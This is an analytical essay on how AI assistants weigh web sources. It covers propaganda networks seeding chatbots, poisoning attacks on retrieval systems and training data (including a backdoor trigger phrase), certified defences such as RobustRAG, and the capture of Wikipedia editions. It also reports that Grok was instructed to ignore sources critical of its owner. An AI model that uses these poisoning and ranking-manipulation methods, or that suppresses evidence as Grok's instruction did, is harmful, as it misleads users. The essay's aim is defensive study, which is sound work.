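A more serious case followed in June 2026. IBTimes UK's *DuckDuckGo AI Falsely Claimed Trump Died After Internet Hoax* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's AI repeated a hoax about political figures dying of rabies. Applying Wikipedia's rule about exceptional claims would have prevented this error. News organizations around the world would report an American president's death within minutes, so the lack of coverage was very strong evidence against the claim. A lack of coverage is not evidence against a claim about hot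 dogs, since news organizations might not report it even if it were true.

### Marketing aimed at AI answers

Companies have a commercial reason to do what Germain did as a joke. He cites a study which found that in about 44% of cases where users asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. He gives the figure from memory and doesn't name the study, so it is only a rough indication. He also found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study put online by the company behind it, and AI financial advice taken from sponsored articles.

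Marketers call this work generative engine optimization, after search engine optimization. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) quotes Hannah Perry of the British think tank Demos, who says the work includes writing new content for language models and editing what is already on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Some of this is harmless, such as rewriting a confusing product page. Her colleague Carl Miller warns that the industry's techniques could easily be used to serve hostile states, though he doesn't accuse the industry of doing so.

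Self-rankings are among the easier kinds of marketing to deal with, because the conflict of interest is obvious. A system can apply Wikipedia's rule for self-published sources and use a company's blog for the price of its software, but not for the claim that the software is the best. Sponsored reviews on other sites are harder to deal with, because the reader has to find out who paid for them.

### Seven signs and what they cost to fake

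Manipulators can now produce good writing with almost no effort and add references with little more. A model that judges pages by their text is vulnerable to both, though in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, adding references didn't make pages more convincing to models. Matching the question more closely did, and that takes even less effort. Checking that each reference exists and supports the claim makes faking harder, because the manipulator then has to fabricate the cited study too. For a medical trial, the system can also look for an entry in a public registry dated before the results, since a fraudster can't backdate an entry later.

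Software can also turn one false page into a thousand variations, which exploits any rule that trusts a claim because many pages repeat it. Repetition sways the models themselves too. Schuster and colleagues found that it did so most when neither of the conflicting statements had a source, so a system that strips out publishers' names makes this attack more effective. The defence is to count pages with the same origin as one source, but wording alone won't reveal the origin if software has paraphrased every copy. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. The usual remedy is to count only identities that are hard to create, such as publishers with a known owner, staff and address.

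Links were the first sign of reliability that people faked on a large scale. Search engines ranked pages partly by the links pointing to them, so spammers built networks of sites that linked to one another, and website owners sold links. PageRank offers some protection because a link from an obscure page counts for little. TrustRank, a method from 2004, goes further. It starts with a small set of pages that people have checked and spreads trust outward along their links, so a spammer gains nothing by linking to good sites unless one links back. Spammers can still buy such a link or post one in a good site's comment section.

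Anyone who wants a site to look established can buy an old domain. Some buyers look for expired domains and use their reputation to promote something unrelated, which Google's spam policies have listed as abuse since 2024. The price depends on the reputation, and buying a whole company, as Red Ventures did with CNET, costs far more than buying an abandoned blog. A system can remove most of the benefit by measuring a domain's age from its last change of owner or subject.

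Manipulators can imitate a trusted name or pay to use one. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights organization, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, founded it in 2021, and both the European Union and the United States have sanctioned it. In the ranking formula that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested, an organization's report has twice the prior of a page of unknown origin, so someone who could get such a group's pages labelled as reports would double the pages' scores. When the researchers gave some planted documents falsely respectable labels, those documents were harder to suppress. The obvious defence is for the system's operator to assign labels using registers and sanctions lists, and to ignore a page's description of itself.

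Advertisers can borrow a respected site's reputation by paying for a sponsored article or press release on it. An AI system can detect this if it scores the site's newsroom and advertising section separately, but not if it gives the whole domain one score.

The same study also contains an optional step that would let a page gain trust just by resembling good ones. It raises each document's prior according to the priors of its three nearest neighbours:

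λ′(d) = λ(d) + 0.1 × Σ sim(d, n) × λ(n)

A forum post with a prior of 0.40 and a similarity of 0.9 to three peer-reviewed papers would rise to about 0.66. The formula caps priors at 1, so a peer-reviewed paper's advantage over the post would shrink from about 2.4 times to 1.5 times. In the experiment this step made little difference and did no obvious harm. But an adversary who knew about it could write a false page that closely followed the published literature except for one number.

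A clean record is the easiest sign of reliability to acquire, because every new site has one. This makes blocklists especially easy to evade. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* describes a propaganda network that keeps adding new domains, so a list of the old ones is always out of date. AI systems can remove this advantage by treating new sites as unknown instead of safe. A record of correct answers is harder to acquire, but an adversary can earn one on questions that don't matter, as the two colluders showed.

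Propaganda sites can end up cited in Wikipedia, even though other editors can delete the citations. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found Wikipedia articles that cited sites in that network. A system that treats every site cited in Wikipedia as reliable would have accepted these sites. A citation that has survived for years in a busy article is better evidence of a site's reliability than one added yesterday to an article nobody reads. The system should also check who benefits from the citation, since some editors are secretly paid.

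### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the sites are in Russian, with names that refer to regions of Ukraine, and that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in a year. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder notes that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Because the network published so much for so few readers, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested in February 2025 that the intended audience was software. It used the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic of flooding the web with claims so that language models will learn or retrieve them.

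There is disagreement about whether this works. The table shows three tests, the last of which concerned the Foundation to Battle Injustice, not the Pravda network.

| Test | False claims | Systems | Answers that repeated or supported them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 15 stories | Ten chatbots | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts | Four chatbots | 5% |
| Demos, published July 2026 | 50 claims, in three languages | Five models | 16.6% |

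In the NewsGuard test, another 48.2% of the answers debunked the story and 18.2% were inconclusive. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticize the test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* because NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts and used obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. They also think NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim even though those answers had flagged it as disinformation.

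For their own test, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, and four of the 34 used the site to support the claim. Most of the other 30 expressed some doubt about the claim, but about ten presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified it as a source of disinformation.

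The citations depended heavily on the prompt. Five prompts came from NewsGuard and produced 14 of the citations. Another five, which the researchers wrote to closely follow details that appeared only in Pravda's stories, produced the other 20. The remaining three, about well-known falsehoods that major outlets had debunked, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is data voids, which are topics that good sources barely cover, so a search finds little except bad ones. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

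This is good evidence that the network hasn't changed chatbots' answers about the war in general. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because a propagandist could also target data voids. An invented story always starts in one, since nobody else has a reason to write about something that didn't happen. The same pattern of citations would appear whether the network flooded the web at random or chose unanswered questions on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids, and Lawfare describes both accidental and deliberate cases.

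The two explanations lead to different remedies. Alyukov and colleagues recommend more good reporting on neglected subjects, and warnings on searches that find few good sources. Extra reporting would help, but Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims and fake images both before and after it had published articles about them. A correction helps only if the system retrieves it and gives it enough weight. Corrections also take more time and money to produce than new false stories. A system could rely less on corrections by declining to repeat a serious accusation that it finds only on sites with no record of accuracy, and saying that it found no reliable source.

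The Demos test suggests that such caution is still needed. Its researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral about 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once. Of the answers, 16.6% served its propaganda, 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

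The models tested were not the products most people use. According to Nilsson-Julien, OpenAI replied that its model, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and was available only to developers, and Mistral similarly distinguished its raw model from its finished assistant. Like the other tests, this one based its questions on the propaganda itself. Hardly anyone asks such questions, so the success rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary users receive false answers.

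Such pages may also enter the data used to train models, and blocking a domain no longer helps once they have. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for them in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. In November 2024 the archive contained 37 pages from the network's English-language site, and a year later it contained about 40,000. That is still tiny compared with the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release, and developers filter the archive before using it.

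The researchers couldn't test whether models had learned this material, because the training data of the only suitable model, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023. Instead, they tested older propaganda by giving the model an article's first sentence and checking whether it could continue the text. It reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times. It could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Many sites in a Chinese network failed to get their text into the archive because the crawler couldn't read the way they displayed it and saved empty pages.

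DFRLab also cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a particular phrase. Getting a model to present a false account of a war as true is much harder when everything else in its training data contradicts that account.

### Poisoned collections

Computer scientists study the same problem by adding false texts to a collection and measuring how often a retrieval system gives the attacker's chosen answer. *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou and colleagues, established this method in 2024. For the attack to work, the search must find a planted text and the model must draw the false answer from it. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time with five planted texts for each target question in a collection of millions.

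The size of the collection gave little protection because the system passed only five texts to its model. Five planted texts could therefore fill every place, leaving the model with nothing to compare them with. A real attack might be harder, because the experiment put the texts straight into the collection, with no web search engine to rank them, and the system ignored who had written them.

Later attacks needed fewer planted texts. The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) often succeeded with only one text per question. One false document was also enough to mislead the research agents in *DRNoise*. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's collection, planted documents made up only 8% of the documents but nearly a third of the top five results, and weighting by type of source barely reduced that share.

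Some defences try to detect planted texts by signs such as unusual similarity to one another. An attacker who knows the test can usually write texts that pass it. Researchers have therefore looked for defences whose protection can be proved whatever the planted text contains, a property called certified robustness.

*RobustRAG*, by Xiang and colleagues (2024), is the standard example. The model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages, and the system then combines the answers. A planted passage can't affect how the model reads the others, even if it contains hidden instructions to the model. In the simplest version, each passage gets one vote. Suppose the leading answer has n₁ votes, the runner-up has n₂, and an attacker can replace at most m passages. At worst, the attacker takes m votes from the leader and gives them all to the runner-up, so the answer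 is safe if

n₁ − m > n₂ + m, or n₁ − n₂ > 2m

Suppose seven of ten passages support one answer, two support another, and one gives no answer. Two planted passages can't change which answer has the majority, since the worst case is a five-to-four split. Three could change it by making the split five to four in favor of the other answer.

The certificate guarantees that the attacker can't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong, because the seven honest passages may share a mistake. Each certificate covers only one question, and questions on which the sources are closely divided get none. Reading passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that require facts from several pages.

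The most doubtful assumption is the limit on m, the number of passages an attacker controls. A limit of two in ten may be reasonable for a company's own document collection, where few people can add files. On the open web, an attacker who can publish two pages can publish two hundred. The assumption is more believable if each publisher gets only one vote, because m then counts publishers, which are harder to create than pages, but the proof then depends on the system's ability to tell publishers apart.

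*ReliabilityRAG*, by Shen and colleagues (2025), combines this approach with judgements about sources. It identifies which documents contradict each other, then looks for the largest group without contradictions, favouring documents that the search engine ranked higher. This makes an attack harder, because the planted pages must also reach the top of the ranking. But it too works only up to a limited number of planted documents, and an attacker who can manipulate the ranking benefits from the preference for high-ranked pages.

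### How Wikipedia meets the same attacks

Wikipedia has always let strangers add text and links, so its editors assume that some will abuse this. Its spam blacklist makes attacks more expensive, because a spammer whose domain is listed must buy another and start again. Since 2007, English Wikipedia has also made spamming less rewarding by tagging its outgoing links to ask search engines not to count them as endorsements. A developer could similarly announce that its system doesn't raise a site's score for a new Wikipedia citation, which would give marketers less reason to plant one.

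The other defence is that anyone can open a cited source and compare it with the article. This works only while the source remains available, so editors also link to saved copies. In early 2026, about 695,000 of these links, on about 400,000 pages, led to archive.today, an anonymously run site unconnected with the Internet Archive.

*English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) describes how Wikipedia editors lost confidence in the archive. In January, someone added code to the site that made visitors' browsers send repeated requests to a small blog in an attempt to overwhelm it. The blog's author, Jani Patokallio, had investigated the archive's ownership in 2023. Editors opened a request for comment on February 7, and more than 200 took part. Many objected to linking readers to a site that used their computers in an attack. The main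 argument for keeping the archive was that some sources survived nowhere else.

On February 18 editors found that the archive had altered some of its saved pages. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack*, the operator had replaced another person's name with Patokallio's in copies of another blog's post, making him appear to have written comments there. Two days later the discussion closed with a consensus to deprecate the site, remove links to it and eventually add it to the spam blacklist. Editors could replace a link with the original page, a copy in another archive, or a source that doesn't need archiving, such as a printed newspaper. An estimated 15% of the links, or about 104,000, had no replacement.

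Some people thought this was an overreaction. One reader, commenting below Mitchsavl's article, had heard of only one case of tampering, in unusual circumstances. Another, commenting on the Tom's Hardware report, argued that changes to a single page don't spoil hundreds of millions of others. Judging by the numbers alone, almost any given copy is still likely to be genuine. But the alterations were concentrated where the operator had an interest, like the errors in the newspaper whose owner held a lottery ticket, and nobody outside knows all of an anonymous operator's interests. Mitchsavl told another critic that someone willing to alter a few pages could use software to alter a great many.

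Editors had trusted the archive because its copies had matched the originals. This track record was accurate and easy to verify, but it was least informative about pages whose originals had disappeared, where readers depended on the archive most. Editors had also had earlier warnings about the site. They blacklisted it in 2013, partly because an unapproved program was adding links to it, and reversed the decision in 2016.

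Retrieval systems also depend on copies. Their indexes hold saved text, and some assistants have read paywalled articles through web archives. When a system first saves a page, it can compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A later mismatch would reveal tampering, but it wouldn't show whether the page was accurately copied in the first place. To check that, the system would need to compare the first copy with a second one from an archive run by a different operator. Doing this for every page would be wasteful, but it is practical for the few pages that support a serious claim about a named person.

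## Capture: who controls the ratings

The operator of archive.today altered copies of sources. Someone who wants to change what readers believe can also take control of the people who judge sources. Capture occurs when a party with an interest in the ratings controls the people or process that produces them. For example, a supplement company that gets its own employees onto the panel that rates health websites has captured the panel, and no longer needs to invent a clinical trial.

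Raters can also be biased without anyone controlling them. If Wikipedia's editors share a liberal outlook, as conservative critics say, their ratings could be skewed even if every editor is sincere. When someone brings good evidence against a rating, sincere but biased raters may be slow to accept it, but the objector can keep arguing and sometimes wins. If the process has been captured, the people in charge can expel the objector or rewrite the rules. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, take a similar distinction from research on governments, between getting the existing rules applied in one's favour and deciding what the rules are.

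A few people may be able to capture a single rating. A noticeboard discussion with only three participants can count towards a source's place on the perennial sources list, so two colluding accounts could form a majority. The reward for capturing a rating also grows as more AI systems copy the ratings.

### Croatian Wikipedia

The best-documented case is the Croatian edition of Wikipedia, which opened in 2003. Its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second group of administrators took over. For a time, the new group's leader was practically the only active bureaucrat, a user who can appoint administrators, so newcomers could gain a post only through personal ties to the group.

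A second leader set up private chat channels, where members agreed on their positions before presenting them in public. A volunteer with powers across all the editions told Kharazian and colleagues that this leader also installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. Checkusers can see the internet addresses behind accounts, which lets them catch people who use more than one. One of the two later fabricated this data to support a claim of innocence. An administrator called Kubura ran about eighty false accounts, which could pose as independent supporters in discussions and elections.

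The group used Wikipedia's rules against its own critics. One administrator, citing a policy against hate speech, blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias. Another editor said administrators watched for additions on LGBT subjects and repeatedly deleted them over details of language or style.

The articles changed accordingly. The Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War, ran a concentration camp at Jasenovac. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, but from 2017 to 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". The Croatian edition also gave historians' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as much lower figures from known Holocaust deniers. One administrator who later lost his powers edited a far-right website and had passed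 off his own writing there as a reliable source.

A random check of Croatian Wikipedia's articles might not have caused much alarm. In 2011 Kubelka and Šoštarić had 24 experts compare 250 of them with their counterparts in the national encyclopedia. The experts judged 91% of the Wikipedia articles neutral, against 98% for the national encyclopedia, and found at most minor errors in 85%, against 92%. Some of the worst text came later, but most articles in any encyclopedia are about subjects such as chemistry or rivers, which nationalists have little reason to falsify. A retrieval system that rated the site by its average accuracy would have treated its articles on the war as reliable too.

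Editors had been complaining since about 2007. In September 2013 a national newspaper put the story on its front page, and Croatia's education minister told students to use other sources, including the English Wikipedia. The group kept control for another seven years. Other Wikipedia communities discussed the problem on Meta-Wiki, the site where they coordinate, but had no effective procedure for removing a wiki's entire leadership.

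Volunteers eventually ended the takeover by documenting Kubura's false accounts. A request for comment led to his ban from all Wikimedia projects in November 2020, and others in the group had lost their powers by March 2021. In June the Wikimedia Foundation published a report by an outside expert, who concluded that the group had controlled the site from at least 2011 to 2020. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in The Signpost, describes the expert's recommendations, which included choosing administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions and exploring a merger with them. The Foundation's head of trust and safety admitted that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

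### Comparing four editions

Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian are close enough for their speakers to understand one another, and each has its own Wikipedia. An older Serbo-Croatian edition serves all of them. Kharazian and colleagues asked why only the Croatian one fell. They interviewed 15 people in 2022, including editors from the Croatian and Serbian editions and volunteers who work across many, and found three conditions that mattered:

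- **Value as a target.** The Croatian and Serbian editions each reached about 4 million devices a month, compared with 2 million for the Serbo-Croatian edition and 1 million for the Bosnian. They also had communities in which nationalist stories found support.
- **Access to posts.** A founder of the Serbian edition gave administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and the power to appoint others after two months. This helped to attract and keep newcomers, and one editor described the community as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers.
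- **Formal limits on power.** The Serbian edition had rules for removing administrators, and only people with accounts at least three months old and enough recent edits could vote. In June 2021 the Croatian edition's page on administrators still described no way to remove one.

Kharazian and colleagues argue that easy access to administrator posts helped protect the Serbian edition from infiltrators, because the rules limited what any administrator could do. In their model, a valuable project is at high risk of capture if it has closed leadership and few rules, at low risk if it has open leadership and firm rules, and at intermediate risk if it has only one of these safeguards.

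The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The comparison rests mainly on two editions that were similarly attractive targets, so almost any difference between them could be the cause. The Serbian edition also had more editors, with an average of 318 active each month compared with 181 for the Croatian edition. None of the researchers spoke the language fluently, and two former Croatian administrators who reportedly played key roles did not reply to interview requests.

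Later events complicate the comparison further. On March 30, 2026, the Foundation banned at least six Serbian Wikipedia editors, including administrators, from all its projects. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that Serbian magazines had accused the edition of nationalist and pro-government bias. It also reports an experienced editor's account that the banned users included both supporters and opponents of the government and did not seem to be a coordinated group. The Foundation gave no public reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards failed after the study or the Foundation overreached.

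A retrieval system should therefore rate each language edition separately. On subjects that matter to national pride, it should also compare editions whose editors have different loyalties. A Croatian speaker who asked about Jasenovac in 2019 would have learned a lot from the disagreement between the Croatian and German articles.

### States, paid editors and organized campaigns

In September 2021 the Foundation banned seven users of Chinese Wikipedia and removed the powers of twelve administrators, citing fears of "infiltration". Later reporting, which Kharazian and colleagues summarize, alleged that administrators had promoted a pro-Beijing view, interfered in elections and harassed other volunteers, in one case by physical assault. China has blocked all of Wikipedia since 2019, so editors there must get around the block to edit. This keeps out many ordinary readers and makes those who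 do edit more vulnerable to pressure.

Persian Wikipedia shows how a government could shape an encyclopedia without controlling any of its administrators. Critics say that its articles rely too much on Iranian state media. The Iranian state licenses newspapers and prosecutes journalists, so an editor who conscientiously follows the established press will often repeat the official account. The state controls the supply of sources here, not the people who rate them, but the result can be much the same. A retrieval system can limit the damage by treating outlets under one government's control as a single source on subjects that the government censors. Persian-language media based abroad can supply another view, though some depend on foreign government funding.

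Businesses have a simpler motive. Since 2014 the Foundation's terms of use have required anyone who edits for pay to disclose it, but some people don't. In 2015 English Wikipedia's administrators blocked 381 accounts involved in a paid editing scheme. The people running it looked for businesses whose draft articles had been rejected and offered to get the articles published for a fee. This was mostly manipulation, since they were planting text. It would become capture if paid editors decided discussions about which sources were reliable, or became administrators.

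Campaigners on both sides of the dispute over Israel and Palestine have organized to influence such discussions. A January 2024 motion on Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard* records that one or more banned editors had been recruiting people since October 2023 to join discussions and make edits that promoted a pro-Israel view. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) describes a 244-page dossier on a Wikipedia channel that a group called Tech for Palestine ran on the chat service Discord.

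The Arbitration Committee closed a major case on the topic in January 2025 and banned eight editors from it. The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* reports that the editors came from both sides. The Jerusalem Post explains that the committee banned them for their conduct, such as insults and misrepresenting sources, and did not rule on what the articles should contain.

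The committee also created a new penalty (Bri 2025, *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*). An editor under it can make no more than a third of their edits in any 30-day period to pages about the conflict. The penalty is meant to discourage people who come to Wikipedia only to fight over one subject. But an editor can make 30 edits about Gaza and still comply by making 60 trivial edits, such as comma corrections, to unrelated pages.

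In April 2025 the committee banned two more editors site-wide for coordinating off the site. According to Jewish Journal, which is critical of the committee, one member had received a link to the dossier months earlier but hadn't opened it because she thought an anonymous download might be unsafe. She later apologized. Another member said that by the time he read the dossier, the committee had already dealt with nearly everything in it that needed action.

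Banning editors doesn't undo their past work. JNS's *Wikipedia banning two anti-Israel editors a ‘significant step,’ expert says* reports on later bans of two veteran editors and quotes Shlomit Lir, a researcher at the University of Haifa, who objects that Wikipedia hasn't repaired the articles those editors influenced. Source ratings can have the same problem, so a developer who uses them could check whether editors later banned for coordination took part in the discussion behind a rating, and whether the closing statement would still make sense without their arguments.

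Rules against recruiting supporters also protect whoever already has the majority. In 2026 English Wikipedia banned its co-founder Larry Sanger after he asked his followers to help him change its rules on how articles represent different viewpoints. A longtime editor, writing in Techdirt's *Wikimedia foundation stories*, says Sanger's proposal was allowed but his way of gathering support broke rules meant to keep discussions fair. That is a good reason for the ban, because otherwise whoever brought the most followers could decide the outcome. But if dissenters leave after losing arguments, as Steinsson found, the dissenters who remain can't easily bring in others who agree with them. Having software invite a random sample of experienced editors would be a fairer way to widen a discussion.

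### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it does | What it costs, or where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public logs of edits, blocks and votes | Let outsiders reconstruct what happened | Expose volunteers to harassment and to governments |
| Detection of multiple accounts | Stops one person from posing as many | Requires access to private data, and misses separate people who coordinate |
| Restrictions on contested topics | Make throwaway accounts less useful | Shut out honest newcomers and favour established editors |
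| Outside review | Can remove leaders whom local editors can't | Is slow, needs people who know the language, and moves power to the reviewer |
| Freedom to copy the project and leave | Gives dissenters a way out | Divides the volunteers, and the original keeps its name and readers |

None of these is enough alone. Croatian Wikipedia had public logs throughout the takeover, and they became useful when people with the power to act examined them. Its checkusers belonged to the group they should have been investigating. On English Wikipedia, only editors with at least 500 edits and 30 days' experience may change articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. A similar rule on Croatian Wikipedia would probably have helped the ruling group, because its members had plenty of experience.

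Leaving has worked at least once. In 2002 many Spanish-speaking editors, worried that Wikipedia would carry advertising, copied their edition and started a rival called Enciclopedia Libre. Wikipedia still has no advertising. The Croatian dissidents had less success. Some moved to the Serbo-Croatian edition, which an editor described to Kharazian and colleagues as a project for "refugees". Most Croatian internet users never came across that edition, because search engines favoured the national ones.

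All these defences except leaving need people to run them. Bluerasberry and colleagues report that English Wikipedia had 411 active administrators in the spring of 2026, the lowest number yet. It had about 1,000 in 2008. Serbian Wikipedia had ten administrators for more than 704,000 articles. Croatian Wikipedia gained editors after the takeover ended. By early 2022, more than 200 people a month were making at least five edits, but that number had fallen to about 135 by July 2024. Software now does some of the work that administrators once did, so the decline doesn't prove that English Wikipedia is less secure. But an organized group would now need fewer administrator posts to have real influence, and there are fewer people to notice one forming.

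### Who could capture an AI system's ratings

A company that runs an AI assistant can change the weighting rule itself, without taking over a community. In February 2025 users found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had instructed its Grok assistant to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking, and the company removed it. If that is right, one employee changed, for every user, how Grok treated evidence about its owner. Users found the instruction only because Grok would reveal its instructions. They could not have read a similar preference if the company had trained it into the model.

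xAI also runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that it launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Grok writes or adapts the articles, and readers can suggest changes but can't make them. *What did Elon change?* compares its sources with Wikipedia's, using the perennial sources list. Generally reliable sources make up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations, a share 39% lower than on Wikipedia, and generally unreliable ones make up 5.4%, which is 86% higher. About one Grokipedia article in 18 cites a blacklisted source, nine times the rate on Wikipedia.

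The study found that Grokipedia also cites very poor sources according to ratings from outside Wikipedia, which matters to readers who think Wikipedia's editors are biased and so reject their list. The figures combine articles that Grokipedia adapted from Wikipedia with those it wrote afresh, so the difference is probably larger among the new ones. When one company replaced a community's rules with its own, the sources changed substantially and there was no independent body to appeal to, though this does not prove that Musk chose the sources.

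The effects can spread to other companies' products. The *Guardian* reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia in answers on several subjects, including Iranian institutions. Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia. Much of its text comes from Wikipedia, so citing it in Wikipedia would often be circular, and an AI system that treated the two as independent sources would often count the same text twice.

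Advertisers could gain influence without anyone ordering it. If an assistant's owner earns money from a hotel chain's advertisements, engineers may be slower to fix a fault that favours the chain. The owner may also have a reason to favour publishers that license their articles to it. An auditor could look for this by measuring how often the assistant recommends or cites a company before and after the company signs a contract with the owner, and comparing the change with the change for similar companies that didn't sign.

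A developer can also buy ratings from a specialist firm, which separates the rater from the assistant's owner but adds the firm's own interests. Those interests depend largely on who pays the firm. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the result. A firm that takes fees from the websites it rates would have the same reason to rate them generously. A firm that sells to AI companies would not, though it might hesitate to downgrade a website owned by its largest customer.

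### Government pressure

Governments can threaten raters as well as infiltrate them. In November 2026 Russia's Prosecutor General warned the Wikimedia Foundation that it could become an "undesirable organisation", and accused it of campaigning to destabilize the country. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026) notes that the office gave no evidence. The designation would block the Foundation's websites in Russia and put Russians who volunteer for it at legal risk, even if they live abroad. If editors stopped contributing out of fear, Russian-language disputes would be left to people the government doesn't threaten.

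American officials have used milder means. In April 2025 Ed Martin, then the acting US attorney in Washington, questioned the Foundation's tax-exempt status and accused it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda. In August two Republican members of Congress, James Comer and Nancy Mace, wrote to the Foundation about organized efforts to bias articles. They requested records, including identifying information about editors the Arbitration Committee had disciplined.

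The officials' concern is reasonable, because the Foundation is a charity with tax privileges, AI systems spread what Wikipedia contains, and Wikipedia's own Arbitration Committee has found coordinated campaigns. But Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argues that Congress has no authority to investigate a private website over its editorial choices, which the American constitution protects. Identifying pseudonymous volunteers would also frighten honest editors along with dishonest ones. Congress could use anonymous statistics to learn how common coordination is, so the request for identities is hard to justify.

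The dispute over NewsGuard, the company that rates news sites, is about money, because many advertisers use its ratings to avoid advertising on unreliable sites. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a poor rating, has long objected. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, began investigating NewsGuard. The FTC also approved a merger of two large advertising groups on conditions that, according to NewsGuard, prevent them from using its ratings. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026.

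The FTC argues that competing advertisers are not allowed to agree to boycott publishers over their politics, and that shared ratings could help them do so. NewsGuard replies that its ratings are constitutionally protected opinions about journalism, and that the government is punishing it for them. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) takes NewsGuard's side. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that federal appeals judges asked the company's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger conditions had caused.

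Neither legal argument settles whether the ratings are accurate. A boycott can be illegal even if every advertiser is right about the outlet, and the law generally protects mistaken opinions. The risk for a developer who licenses ratings is that a rating firm facing an expensive fight over one outlet may rate the next one more leniently. Using several raters in different countries would reduce this risk. The developer could also look for ratings that rise when the outlet's record of errors and corrections hasn't improved.

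### Public and secret ratings

A company could try to avoid these pressures by keeping its ratings secret. Publishers would have nothing to campaign against, and manipulators wouldn't know which websites to buy or imitate. Search engines have long withheld the details of their ranking methods to make manipulation harder.

Secrecy gives less protection than it seems to, because anyone can ask an assistant questions and see what it cites. Suppose a marketer changes a page and the assistant then cites it in 45% of relevant answers instead of 30%. Testing 200 questions before the change and 200 after would usually detect the difference, which is about three standard errors. A marketing firm can afford to do this every week, but a small publisher with an unfairly low rating probably can't. Even if it did, it would learn only that the assistant seldom cites it, not why.

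Secret ratings also make capture harder to detect. The perennial sources list attracts complaints partly because people can read it, follow the links to the discussions and count how many outlets of each political leaning have a bad rating. Critics of a secret list would have to guess at its ratings. If a company with a secret list lowered the rating of a newspaper that was investigating it, the newspaper might never find out.

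Public ratings do help manipulators see which domains are worth buying, and they give publishers a reason to sue or to recruit supporters. A company can reduce these problems without hiding the ratings by keeping parts of its checking process secret, much as schools publish a syllabus but keep the questions secret until the exam. It could publish each source's rating, the reasons for it and a dated record of every change, while keeping secret which claims it will check next and how it detects false accounts. Independent auditors could inspect the secret part, provided that the company can't choose them alone or dismiss them for an unwelcome report.
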